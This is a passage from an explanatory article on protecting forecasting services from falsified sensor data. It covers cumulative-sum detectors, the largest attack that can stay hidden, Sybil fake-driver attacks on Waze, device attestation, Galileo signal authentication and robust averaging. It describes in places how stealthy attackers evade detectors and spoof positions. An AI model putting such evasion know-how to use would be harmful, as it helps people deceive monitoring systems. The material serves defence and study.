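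A common shortcut is to assume that residuals follow a normal distribution, which again puts 0.27% of them beyond three standard deviations. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) warns that the real false-alarm rate can then be much higher than planned. Without the assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one residual in nine lies that far out. To guarantee a rate of 0.27% for every possible distribution, the threshold would have to be about 19 standard deviations. The paper uses a generalised form of the inequality to give such a guarantee, but notes that the more strictly a threshold limits false alarms, the more damage a hidden attack can do.

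### The cumulative sum

A threshold test treats each residual separately, so it can miss a small error that lasts. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the residuals up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here r(t) is the residual at time t, k is an allowance that the software subtracts at every reading, and h is the alarm limit. The sum starts at zero and resets to zero after an alarm. The allowance tends to keep ordinary noise from accumulating in the sum.

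With k = 1 minute, h = 5 minutes and no noise, a steady error of two minutes adds one minute to the sum at each reading. The sum reaches the limit at the fifth reading and exceeds it at the sixth.

| Steady error | Sum after each reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0, 0, 0, … | Never |
| 1.5 minutes | 0.5, 1, 1.5, … | 11th reading |
| 2 minutes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6th reading |
| 4 minutes | 3, 6 | 2nd reading |
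| 7 minutes | 6 | 1st reading |

This formula detects only readings that are too high, so a second sum, with −r(t) in place of r(t), is used to detect those that are too low. *RIDES*, a design for detecting intrusions in sensor networks, uses cumulative sums because they combine information from several readings and so reveal small shifts better than other control charts.

### How large an error can stay hidden?

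Researchers often judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that this measure fails if the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, because such an attacker can adapt to any threshold and the share caught is then zero. They instead measure how far an undetected attack can move the system in a given time, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. Engineers can use the same measure for accidental faults, which can also stay below the threshold.

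For a cumulative sum, the limit follows from the formula. S rises by at least r(t) − k at every reading, so if there has been no alarm after n readings,

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) ≤ n × k + h

The average error is therefore at most k + h/n, a bound that approaches k as the error continues. For a threshold test, the bound is the threshold, however long the error lasts.

The detectors in the next table have equal false-alarm rates so that they can be compared fairly. If genuine residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one minute, each detector gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or every 31 hours on a segment with one reading every five minutes. The cumulative sums run in pairs, one for each direction.

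| Detector | Largest hidden error in one reading | Largest average over an hour | Largest average in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 minutes | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Cumulative sums, k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | 5.3 min | 0.9 min | 0.5 min |
| Cumulative sums, k = 0.25, h = 8.01 | 8.3 min | 0.9 min | 0.25 min |

The cumulative sums can miss larger single errors than a threshold test would, but they catch much smaller lasting ones. The service could run the two tests together to catch both kinds of error, but it would get more false alarms.

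The possible forecast error depends on how the model uses the readings. If a delivery estimate adds up ten such segments, testing each segment separately would allow the total to be up to 30 minutes too long. Testing the whole trip would be stricter. If the segments vary independently, the trip time has a standard deviation of √10 minutes, or about 3.2 minutes, so a threshold of 9.5 minutes gives the same false-alarm rate as the test on a single segment.

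These limits apply to a reading's distance from its expected value, so the error can exceed the limit if the expected value is wrong. A small limit also gives little protection when a model is very sensitive, as GenCast is.

### Tests on industrial systems

Urbina and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, false readings hid the rising level in a tank, which overflowed if the true level was more than 0.3 metres above the reported one. The team ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. The threshold test prevented an overflow only when it was strict enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative sum test prevented an overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, a rate based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

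More accurate predictions also tightened the limit. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the filters. Reaching that level took less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, and more than five when it used a detailed nonlinear one. Neither model could prevent the damage indefinitely.

The cumulative sum also did better on records from a working US water utility. The limit there tightened further when the model predicted a signal from a closely related one as well as from that signal's past values. The courier service could likewise predict order counts from the number of busy couriers as well as from earlier orders. But no equation predicts dinner orders as exactly as a simple physical equation describes a water tank, so the service would have larger ordinary residuals and need a looser limit.

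Urbina and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator in a plant can evade detection completely by making the readings match the predictions while the plant moves into an unsafe state.

Later researchers have continued to judge detectors this way, according to the review in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*. Others have proposed changing the threshold over time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) weighs false alarms against the damage an attack does before detection, which varies with time. On that reasoning, a delivery service should use a stricter threshold at dinner time than at 3 a.m. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold at random, so that some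 periods have few false alarms and others limit the damage from hidden attacks.

### When the prediction follows the false readings

All of these limits become much weaker if the detector bases its expected values on the false readings. Suppose the ordering system starts recording 400 orders every day instead of the true 300, and the service uses a cumulative sum with k = 30 and h = 150. If the expected count stays at 300, the residual is 100 every day. The sum rises to 70, 140 and then 210, which passes h and triggers the alarm on the third day. If the expected count is the previous day's count, the residual is 100 on the first day and zero afterwards. The sum reaches 70 and then falls to 40, 10 and zero, so there is no alarm.

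Pretrained forecasting models can have the same weakness. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a test on data from a water treatment plant. The forecast error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between. The detector therefore missed almost all of the abnormal period.

The European aircraft-data centre reduces this risk by comparing winds with forecasts at least nine hours old. The courier service could likewise keep a reference that it updates only with verified counts. After a real and lasting rise in demand, however, the alarms would continue until someone updated the reference.

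### Why most alarms can be false

As with validation rules, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong when false readings are rare. Suppose a service receives a million readings a day, of which 100 are false, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the correct readings. It raises about 1,090 alarms a day, of which only 90, or about one in 12, are for false readings.

Catching every false reading would add only ten correct alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 190 alarms, nearly half of them correct. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms, partly because a rate such as 0.1% means little unless the reader knows how rare attacks are.

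Grouping the alarms also helps. Suppose the million readings fall into 10,000 groups of 100, each covering one street for a short period, and staff look only at groups with at least three alarms. If false alarms were independent, only one or two groups a day would reach three by chance, and five groups with 20 false readings each would almost certainly stand out. In practice, false alarms are not independent, because an event such as a burst water pipe slows every phone on the street, and that group can look just like a coordinated falsification.

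### Simple and learned detectors

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of series with labelled anomalies. Many older benchmark results are unreliable. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, found similar spikes that were labelled differently, series with most of their anomalies near the end, and data sets that labelled only the most prominent anomaly.

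They also criticise a popular scoring method called point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole anomaly if it flags any point in it. A program that flags 1% of points at random has a 95% chance of hitting an anomaly 300 points long, and one hit earns credit for all 300. Random scores can therefore beat the best detectors. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, which analyses 37 scoring methods, attributes the continuing uncertainty about which detectors are best to flawed evaluation.

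Liu and Paparrizos built a replacement, TSB-AD, with 1,070 checked series from 40 data sets. Its main measure, VUS-PR, runs from 0 to 1. It combines results from all possible thresholds and gives some credit for high scores just before or after an anomaly. In their tests of 40 detectors, simple statistical methods often did better than neural networks.

A simple method, MMPAD, still led the published ranking in April 2026. It compares each stretch of a series with all the others and flags stretches that have no close match (Yeh, 2026, *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*). In November, *HieraNTP* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher scores for a learned detector. The table compares these two methods with USAD, an older neural network, and KMeansAD, which sorts stretches into clusters and flags those far from any cluster.

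| Detector | Method | VUS-PR, single series | VUS-PR, several related series |
|---|---|---|---|
| HieraNTP | Neural network plus decision trees trained on labelled anomalies | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| MMPAD | Distance to the closest matches | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| KMeansAD | Clustering | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| USAD | Neural network trained without anomaly labels | 0.36 | 0.30 |

HieraNTP learns to forecast series, then compares its forecasts with the actual data over stretches of 8 to 256 readings. It records errors in level, variability and shape separately, and the decision trees learn which combinations matter. When Li and colleagues reduced these records to their mean and maximum, the scores fell to 0.45 and 0.34, so a single residual discards much of the useful information.

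Much of HieraNTP's advantage over MMPAD may come from the labels, which a courier service would seldom have for false readings. The published version also uses data from after each reading, so it is better for reviewing stored data than for raising live alarms. On TAB, another recent benchmark, HieraNTP again came first, but k-means clustering, a method from 1967, came second overall for both single and related series.

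The evidence on pretrained foundation models is mixed. *When Foundation Models are One-Liners* found five families of these models no better at detecting anomalies than two one-line formulas, one of which is the variance in a moving window. One explanation, from Kim, Yoon and colleagues in *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models*, is that these models can reconstruct abnormal data as accurately as normal data. Their method corrects for this, and it beat both statistical and deep-learning detectors on 40 data sets. In *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling*, the foundation model Chronos-2 had the best results on two drilling tasks, but its advantage depended on the task. A service could reasonably start with a simple detector and replace it only with one that does better on the service's own data.

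A high benchmark score shows that a detector finds unusual behaviour, but that behaviour may be genuine. Li and colleagues give an example in which the labels treat missing peaks as normal and disrupted cycles as anomalies, although both break the earlier pattern. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise argues that one cannot tell from the data alone whether an event is an anomaly, because the answer depends on the application.

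### Detection on falsified electricity data

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, tested detectors on three sets of electricity consumption records, some of which they had falsified. They used one program to search for small changes that mislead a forecasting model and another to generate realistic-looking anomalies. In their detector, six small models use different evidence, such as the statistics of the readings and how well the earlier part of the record predicts the later part. A seventh model combines the results and accepts or rejects the record.

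Shi and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of falsified records caught. The best version of their detector scored above 0.91 in all six tests, while the built-in detector of TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, never scored above 0.32. This comparison favours the new detector because the team trained it on labelled clean and falsified records, while TimeGPT's detector only checks whether readings fall outside a predicted range. When the team built their detector around TimesFM instead of TimeLLM, its F1 fell to about 0.78 in two of the tests.

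In another comparison, the best version caught 96.2% of the falsified records and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones, and 96.9% of its alarms were correct. These rates imply that more than 40% of the test records were false. If only one record in 1,000 were false, about 4% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### Storms, strikes and drift

Real events can produce large residuals that last for hours, as a falsification might. For example, a rail strike can fill the roads with cars, and a storm can raise a day's orders from 300 to 450. Such events are too rare for a detector to learn much about them. Shi and colleagues' system searches each customer's past data for a clean record similar to a flagged one. It found a close enough match for 94% of flagged records under ordinary seasonal conditions, but for only 55% during rare events.

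Drift monitoring uses many of the same statistics as anomaly detection, but to find out whether conditions have changed so much that the model needs retraining. If the change is real, the new readings should enter the training data soon, but false readings should stay out. A system that retrains automatically whenever it detects drift could train the next model on false data. Drift monitors also usually compare whole distributions over days or weeks, so they can miss a single false holiday count. Gradually falsified readings can look like ordinary growth.

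According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the main challenge in the field is distinguishing true anomalies from such shifts, model flaws and harmless fluctuations. The survey describes a detector whose score engineers can read directly as a false-alarm rate. This makes thresholds easier to set, but the score doesn't show what caused the alarm.

### Evidence that separates the two

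A real event usually has effects beyond the reading that triggered the alarm. The table shows what the courier service might see if its count jumps from 300 to 400 orders.

| Evidence | Real surge | Duplicate or false records |
|---|---|---|
| Idle couriers | Fewer than usual | About as many as usual |
| Delivery times | Longer | Normal |
| Restaurants | Many are busier | Extra orders may come from one system or a few accounts |
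| Timing | Often follows a storm, a match or a holiday | May follow a software update or an outage |

Suppose that a jump of this size comes from a real event ten times a year and from false data once. Given only the jump, the chance that the data is false is 1 in 11, or 9%. Suppose also that the number of idle couriers falls in 90% of real surges and, by coincidence, in 10% of false ones. If the number has not fallen, the odds that the data is false rise from 1:10 to 9:10, or 47%. If delivery times are also normal, and this sign is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the odds rise to 81:10, or 89%.

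In practice the second sign would add less, because delivery times depend partly on how many couriers are idle. A false reading also looks more believable during a real storm. Counts that all come from one faulty or compromised system can agree with one another and still be wrong, so evidence from an independent source is stronger.

The outcome is often the clearest evidence of whether a reading is true, but it comes late, if at all. If couriers keep crossing a supposedly jammed street in two minutes, the report of a jam is false, but the routing engine may have sent them all another way, leaving no crossings to check. To check an order count, the service may have to wait half an hour for the deliveries to finish, and by then it has already given other customers a forecast.

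## How can the source of a reading be checked?

A service can ask for evidence that a real device took a reading at the reported place, and it can compare the reading with an independent source. These checks make it much harder to invent large numbers of devices. They are less effective against a genuine device whose sensor has received a false signal, because only the measurement is wrong.

A reading's value often doesn't identify its source, because a program on someone's computer can report the same 3 km/h as a courier's phone. Many services have little other evidence. The security tester wunderwuzzi23 writes in *Red Teaming Telemetry Systems* that servers receiving telemetry often have very weak authentication or none, and describes an exercise that sent a company millions of false records. The company's dashboards then showed the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as the most popular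 machine running its software. A list of permitted machines would have stopped those records, but not false ones with ordinary values.

| Check | What it adds | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Account registration | Someone completed the sign-up | Accounts that a program opened |
| Encounters between phones | The phone was near other real phones | A real phone that sends a false position |
| Signature | The key's holder sent this exact record | A false measurement |
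| Device attestation | A genuine phone is running the genuine app | A false signal at the sensor |
| Authenticated satellite message | The navigation data came from the satellite system | Genuine signals that someone has rebroadcast |
| Independent source | Another instrument agrees | An error that affects both |

### A thousand fake drivers

The Technion experiment on Waze used 15 fake drivers. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) ran 1,000 fake drivers from one ordinary server. They chose nearly empty roads, ran their tests mostly before dawn and stopped if a real Waze user came near.

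On an empty road, one slow fake vehicle was enough to put a jam on the map. This happened on every road tested, in six US states and British Columbia. Without other traffic, a false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes. When 1,000 fake vehicles moved slowly along a remote Texas highway, the jam appeared after five minutes and stayed for the rest of the one-hour test.

Real traffic makes this harder. By mixing slow and fast fake cars, Wang and colleagues inferred how Waze combined conflicting speeds:

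displayed speed = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) / number of cars

With three genuine cars at 30 km/h and one fake at 10 km/h, the plain average is 25 km/h and this rule gives 28.75 km/h. With three fakes and one genuine car, the average is 15 km/h and the rule gives 11.25 km/h. The rule therefore reduces the effect of fakes on the estimate while genuine cars are in the majority, but increases it once fakes outnumber them. Google Maps probably used a different rule in 2020, since one real car cleared the jam that Weckert's 99 phones had caused.

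Google Maps, which takes some data from Waze, showed false reports of accidents and roadworks about two minutes later and without verification, but it did not show the false jams. A service that buys or shares data can thus import errors that its own checks on devices would never detect.

### Using encounters to find fakes

Mobile-phone masts could in principle confirm where a phone is, but Wang and colleagues judged that this would require too much new equipment. Tamper-proof location hardware would help only if every phone had it. Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper test, which shows that a phone physically exists but not where it is now.

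When two phones seem to be close together, the server sends one of them a random network name to broadcast over Wi-Fi. The other phone scans for networks and sends the name it receives back to the server. Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct name is evidence that the phones were near each other. In tests with two cars travelling at about 65 mph (105 km/h), the exchange worked 98% of the time at distances below 80 metres, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

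Over months, these encounters form a network in which each phone is a point and each link is weighted by the number of meetings. An attacker's fake phones can form any number of links with each other, but they can connect to genuine phones only through physical phones that the attacker carries.

To rank the phones, Wang and colleagues adapted SybilRank, a method for finding fake accounts in social networks. It starts with a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi access points at known addresses, and gives them all the trust. At each step, every point divides its trust among its neighbours in proportion to the weights:

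new trust of phone v = sum over its neighbours u of (trust of u × weight of link u–v / total weight of u's links)

After a few steps, the software divides each phone's trust by the total weight of its links and ranks the phones by the resulting score. The phones with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Suppose a genuine phone has one unit of trust and has met ten phones once each, including the attacker's real phone. Each of those ten phones receives 0.1. If the attacker's phone also has ten links, nine of them to fakes, each fake receives only 0.01 at the next step. The process has to stop early because trust would otherwise eventually spread through the whole network.

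The team tested the ranking on a simulated network of 10,000 genuine phones and, in the main test, 1,000 fakes. Their score was the chance that a random fake ranks below a random genuine phone, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. When all the fakes depended on one real phone, the score stayed above 0.98, even after 50,000 encounters with genuine users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to bring the score down to 0.5. Smaller groups of fakes were harder to find. With one real phone, the score was 0.99 for 100 fakes but 0.90 for 20.

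Deciding which phones to block from these scores also requires a cutoff. To illustrate the error rates, Wang and colleagues labelled the lowest-scoring 10% of 11,000 phones as fake, or 1,100 phones. Only 1,000 were fake, so even a perfect ranking would mislabel 100 genuine phones. With only 20 fakes among 10,000 genuine phones, the same rule would mislabel at least 982.

The team used a simulation because no public record of individual movements was large enough, and they warn that real cities may give different results. New users and drivers in remote areas would have few encounters, so they might rank near the fake devices. The defence limits only the number of invented devices, so the phones in Weckert's handcart, which were real, could have passed.

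### Fakes that travel together

Another method, suited to cars that communicate by radio with roadside units, is to look for tracks that are too similar. If one car pretends to be six, all six identities must pass the units with that car, so their tracks resemble each other.

*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) describes a design in which each vehicle signs its track and submits it to every roadside unit it passes. The unit rejects the track if fewer than 90% of the points lie on the road from the previous unit. It also checks that the points move steadily away from the previous unit and towards the current one.

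A central server then compares every pair of accepted tracks by their discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the shortest leash that would let a person walk one track and a dog the other without either turning back. The server groups tracks that are close together and treats every vehicle in a group, even a group of two, as suspect.

Khan and colleagues simulated traffic on a map of Dhaka and compared their method with an older one that makes vehicles solve computing puzzles.

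| Test with 160 to 200 vehicles, 10% malicious | New method | Puzzle method |
|---|---|---|
| Fake and malicious vehicles caught | 94–95% | 97–98% |
| Honest vehicles wrongly flagged | 1–2% | 4–5% |

With only 30 to 60 vehicles, the new method did better on both measures, and its detection rate reached 99%. It sets its grouping distance automatically, while the puzzle method needs labelled examples from each new area.

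The low false-alarm rate may not hold in real traffic. The map covered 875 square kilometres, so even the busier test had only about one vehicle per four or five square kilometres. The vehicles also had random routes and starting times, whereas on a commuter road many genuine cars follow almost the same track within seconds of each other. Two couriers who leave one restaurant for the same block of flats could also be grouped together. A delivery platform also has no roadside units, so a fake phone could report a track that resembles no other.

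### Signatures and attestation

A digital signature protects a record on its way to the server. The device calculates the signature from the record and a secret key, and the server checks it with a matching public key:

signature = Sign(secret key, value and time)

Verify(public key, value and time, signature) = valid or invalid

The signature check fails if someone changes a reading from 30 km/h to 3 km/h in transit. The receiver can also use the signed time to detect when someone resends an old record.

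A program that imitates a phone can have a key too, so the server needs to know what kind of device holds the key. In device attestation, a protected chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is a genuine model running an unmodified app, and the server verifies the statement with the manufacturer's public key.

Genuine phones can fail attestation because they are old or have modified software. If fakes are rare, most phones that fail may be genuine, so a failure alone doesn't show that a phone is fake.

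Neither method protects the sensor. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) exposed a commercial vehicle unit to counterfeit satellite signals. The unit calculated false positions and speeds and sent them to a genuine roadside unit, which did not detect the deception. A signature would not have helped, because the vehicle unit was genuine and would have signed the false values.

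In that test, some of the reported accelerations were close to 20 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can reach. A check against a simple physical limit could therefore have flagged them, even though the sender was genuine. Signed readings still need the usual checks on their values.

### Authenticated satellite signals

One way to protect the sensor is to authenticate the satellite signals it receives. A receiver calculates its position from the navigation message, which gives the satellites' orbits and clocks, and from ranging measurements, which give the time each signal took to arrive. Europe's Galileo system now authenticates the navigation message through a free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

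A Galileo satellite sends its message with a short code calculated from the message and a key that is still secret. It publishes the key later. The receiver stores the message and the code, then repeats the calculation when the key arrives. If the codes match, the message came from Galileo, because nobody else had the key when the code arrived. The code has 40 bits (Simon, 2026, *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*), so a random guess would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

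The method depends on the receiver's clock. Anyone can calculate a valid code once the key is public, so the receiver must know whether the message arrived before then. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) identifies replayed signals and receivers whose clocks are wrong as remaining weaknesses.

The European Commission declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph with OSNMA to record driving times, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Many other receivers need only new software to use OSNMA, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). OSNMA helps a receiver recognise navigation data that Galileo did not send, but the European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that it neither prevents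 spoofing nor protects against jamming.

A genuine message can still arrive with a false travel time, for example when someone rebroadcasts real satellite signals. A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, will use encrypted ranging signals to address part of this problem. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the new signals for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from them. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), validation will take place in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

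Failed authentication does not prove spoofing, because jamming can also cause it. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reproduces a summary by researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute, who recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia. They found that authentication failed for some satellites even though there were no spoofing signals. If a service rejected every unauthenticated position, a jammer could therefore make it discard genuine readings.

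OSNMA does not yet help with many forecasts. It does not protect the aircraft wind measurements used in weather forecasts, because airliners' navigation equipment relies on GPS alone (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Turbulence*). The Galileo programme plans to authenticate GPS navigation messages too, but certifying new aviation equipment takes a long time.

OSNMA also gives its result only to the receiver, so the server has no evidence that the signal was checked. A program created the fake drivers on Waze by sending invented coordinates, without a satellite receiver. A delivery service would also need attestation to confirm that a real phone had checked the signal.

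### Quality indicators that stay high

Aircraft broadcast their own estimates of how reliable their reported positions are. The navigation accuracy category for position (NACp) indicates how close the true position probably is to the reported one. The navigation integrity category (NIC) gives the radius of a circle around the reported position that should contain the true one. Felux and colleagues use the NIC to map jamming because it typically falls from above 6 to 0 when a receiver loses the satellite signals.

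Spoofing can leave both indicators high because the aircraft's equipment estimates quality from the signals it receives. Counterfeit signals that are consistent with each other can produce a wrong position with a good quality score.

Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, examined 607 million aircraft reports collected over three months in Northeast Asia. For about five weeks of that period, an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon in South Korea. In those weeks, 54,309 reports implied a speed above 650 metres per second, far faster than an airliner. Inaccurate clocks in the ground receivers can also produce such speeds, so the researchers compared each position with the rest of the aircraft's track and confirmed only 3,065 of the reports as anomalies.

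More than 99% of the anomalies had a high NIC, and more than 99% had a high NACp, so a filter based on either indicator would have let almost all of them through. The anomalies formed 250 clusters involving several aircraft during the warning period, none in the four weeks before it and 19 in the four weeks after. This timing suggests interference, though Park and colleagues did not measure the cause directly. They also searched only for sudden jumps, so the 99% figures do not apply to all interference.

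The indicators can also stay low long after the interference ends. Felux and colleagues studied 397 flights to America that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 10% were still broadcasting indicators of severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the Atlantic. A strict filter would discard their readings even though they were thousands of kilometres from the spoofing.

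### Comparing independent sources

A better test uses a measurement that does not depend on the suspect signal. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues compare an aircraft's GPS altitude with the altitude from its air-pressure sensor. The two normally differ, but the difference should change only gradually. A sudden change suggests that the GPS altitude is false.

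Ground stations can also locate an aircraft without using its reported position. They record when the same transmission reaches each station:

distance to B − distance to A = speed of light × (arrival time at B − arrival time at A)

If a transmission reaches station A 100 microseconds before station B, the aircraft is 30 kilometres closer to A. Each pair of stations narrows the possible positions to a curved surface, and several pairs give a location. A false position inside the message does not affect the calculation. The method needs enough stations within range and accurate clocks. If the clocks take their time from GPS, GPS interference could affect them too.

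Other comparisons work in a similar way.

| Reading | Independent source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's GPS position | Mobile mast that serves the phone | Locates the phone only to an area, not a street |
| Ship's reported position | Satellite image | Shows only the moment when the satellite passes |
| Station's temperature | Neighbouring stations | Misses or rejects a truly local event |

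A satellite image could have shown that a tanker reporting a position inland was not there, but a forecast due before the next image would still have used the false position. Comparing readings with others taken nearby made the jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport look suspicious.

Two sources can disagree without either being false. GPSPATRON's *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea*, a study with Gdynia Maritime University, found no correlation between interference at ground level and interference detected from aircraft. An aircraft at cruising height has a line of sight to transmitters that are below the horizon for a receiver at sea level. A lack of interference at a port therefore does not show that aircraft above it have accurate positions.

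The second source may be wrong too. Lo and colleagues used ships' position reports to study interference near Kaliningrad. One ship sent many positions from almost the same place and then seemed to jump into port. Its equipment had probably lost GPS and kept sending estimated positions, so those reports could not have confirmed anyone else's position.

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If two sources are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If half of each source's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong at least 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. The speed reading from a courier's GPS receiver is therefore much weaker confirmation of the receiver's position reading than a restaurant's record of when the courier arrived.

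### Limits on accounts and suppliers

A service can also limit how much any one source contributes. If a source's weight in an average is at most c and its value is wrong by e, the error can move the average by at most c × e.

Suppose 20 genuine phones report crossing times of two minutes, and one party's 20 accounts report 20 minutes. The average is 11 minutes. If the service limits that party to 10% of the weight, the average is 3.8 minutes. A 10% limit on each account would change nothing, because each already has only 2.5% of the weight. Limiting the party's weight works only if the service can tell which accounts belong together, which is the purpose of the tests for fake devices.

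Limits on how often an account may report have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could get around them by using more fake devices. They also warn against ignoring every road with contradictory reports, since an attacker could then disable the service by contradicting genuine drivers.

Limiting the weight of each supplier's readings helps protect an estimate from accidental faults. Suppose 60% of the phones on a road come from one manufacturer, and a faulty update makes them all report 7.2 minutes instead of two. The median is then 7.2 minutes. If the service limits each manufacturer to 30% of the weight and gives the rest to the other phones, the weighted median stays at two minutes. The limit also makes the estimate less precise on normal days. With 100 phones that have equal and independent errors, it makes the random error of the average about 17% larger.

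### Privacy, coverage and older devices

Checking a source usually means collecting more data about people. An encounter network, for example, records which phones were near each other. Random network names stop bystanders from recognising a phone, but the server still has a record of who met whom.

Location data can also leak. Wang and colleagues used Waze's display of nearby users to follow one of their own test devices, and captured 16 of its 18 position reports on a drive through Los Angeles. In April 2016, Waze released an app version that reported positions only while the user was driving. The researchers estimated that this cut the tracking data for a typical user by a factor of nearly ten. The change improved privacy but left fewer points for checking whether a track was real.

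Felux and colleagues point out that the volunteer receivers behind their aircraft data are concentrated in wealthy countries, so oceans and much of Africa have little or no monitoring. Encounter tests also have poor coverage on empty roads, where a single false phone has the most influence.

Strict checks can also exclude older devices. When Wang and colleagues ran their tests, the newest version of Waze required a text message to open an account, but the service still accepted older versions that did not. Rejecting those versions would have cut off anyone who could not update.

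Excluding genuine phones can make a forecast easier to distort. Suppose five genuine phones cross a side street in two minutes, and a sixth passes attestation but reports 20 minutes because it has received false satellite signals. The average is five minutes. If the service rejects three of the five accurate phones because they are too old for attestation, the average rises to eight minutes. If it gives those three half weight instead, the average is six.

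## How can damage be limited when a false reading gets through?

A service can limit how far one reading moves an average, train its model to react less to false inputs, and restrict the decisions that follow from a doubtful forecast. Most of these measures also slow the response to real changes, so the service has to choose how much accuracy to give up under normal conditions. Some come with a mathematical guarantee, but usually only against small falsifications.

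### Robust averages and real jams

Using the median travel time limits the effect of a few phones sending false readings, but it also hides the start of a real jam. Suppose 20 phones cross a road segment while a jam is forming. The first 12 take two minutes each, and the last eight take 20. The mean is 9.2 minutes, but the median is still two.

Trimmed means and clipping are compromises between the two. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Clipping replaces every reading beyond a limit with the limit. The table compares the methods in this jam and on a clear road, where two false phones report 20 minutes and 20 genuine ones report two minutes.

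| Method | Clear road, two false phones | Real jam, 8 of 20 phones slow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.6 min | 9.2 min |
| Median | 2.0 min | 2.0 min |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | 2.0 min | 8.8 min |
| Mean after clipping at 5 minutes | 2.3 min | 3.2 min |

The trimmed mean looks best here because it drops as many high readings as there are false phones. With four false phones, two false readings would remain after trimming and the estimate would be 3.8 minutes. A service that expects more false phones has to trim more readings, and trimming all but the middle one or two gives the median.

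A courier who enters the road now will probably need about 20 minutes, so none of the four estimates is right for the jam. The median of the last ten crossings would be 20 minutes, because eight of them are slow. But six false phones could control that median, whereas it would take 11 to control the median of the last 20 crossings.

Robust averages are also less precise when every reading is true. With many readings and normally distributed ordinary errors, the median's random error is about 25% larger than the mean's. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 10% of readings has a random error about 3% larger than the mean's.

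The service could calculate both the mean and the median and monitor the difference between them. A difference of seven minutes is a good reason to check whether deliveries on that road are late, although it doesn't show whether the slow phones are genuine.

### Training a model on false inputs

In adversarial training, engineers train a model on falsified inputs but keep the true outcomes as labels, so that it learns to forecast well despite the errors. The strict version solves this problem:

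minimise over θ the average of [maximum error(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with size(δ) ≤ ε]

For each training example, the software searches for the most harmful change to the input within a set limit, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the resulting error. This doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand false readings, because the search can miss the most harmful change and the model may still fail on changes larger than the limit.

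*Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version, which creates the false training inputs with fixed formulas instead of a search, for example by multiplying a block of readings by a constant. Its neural network forecasts the next day's average electricity demand from the past week's hourly readings.

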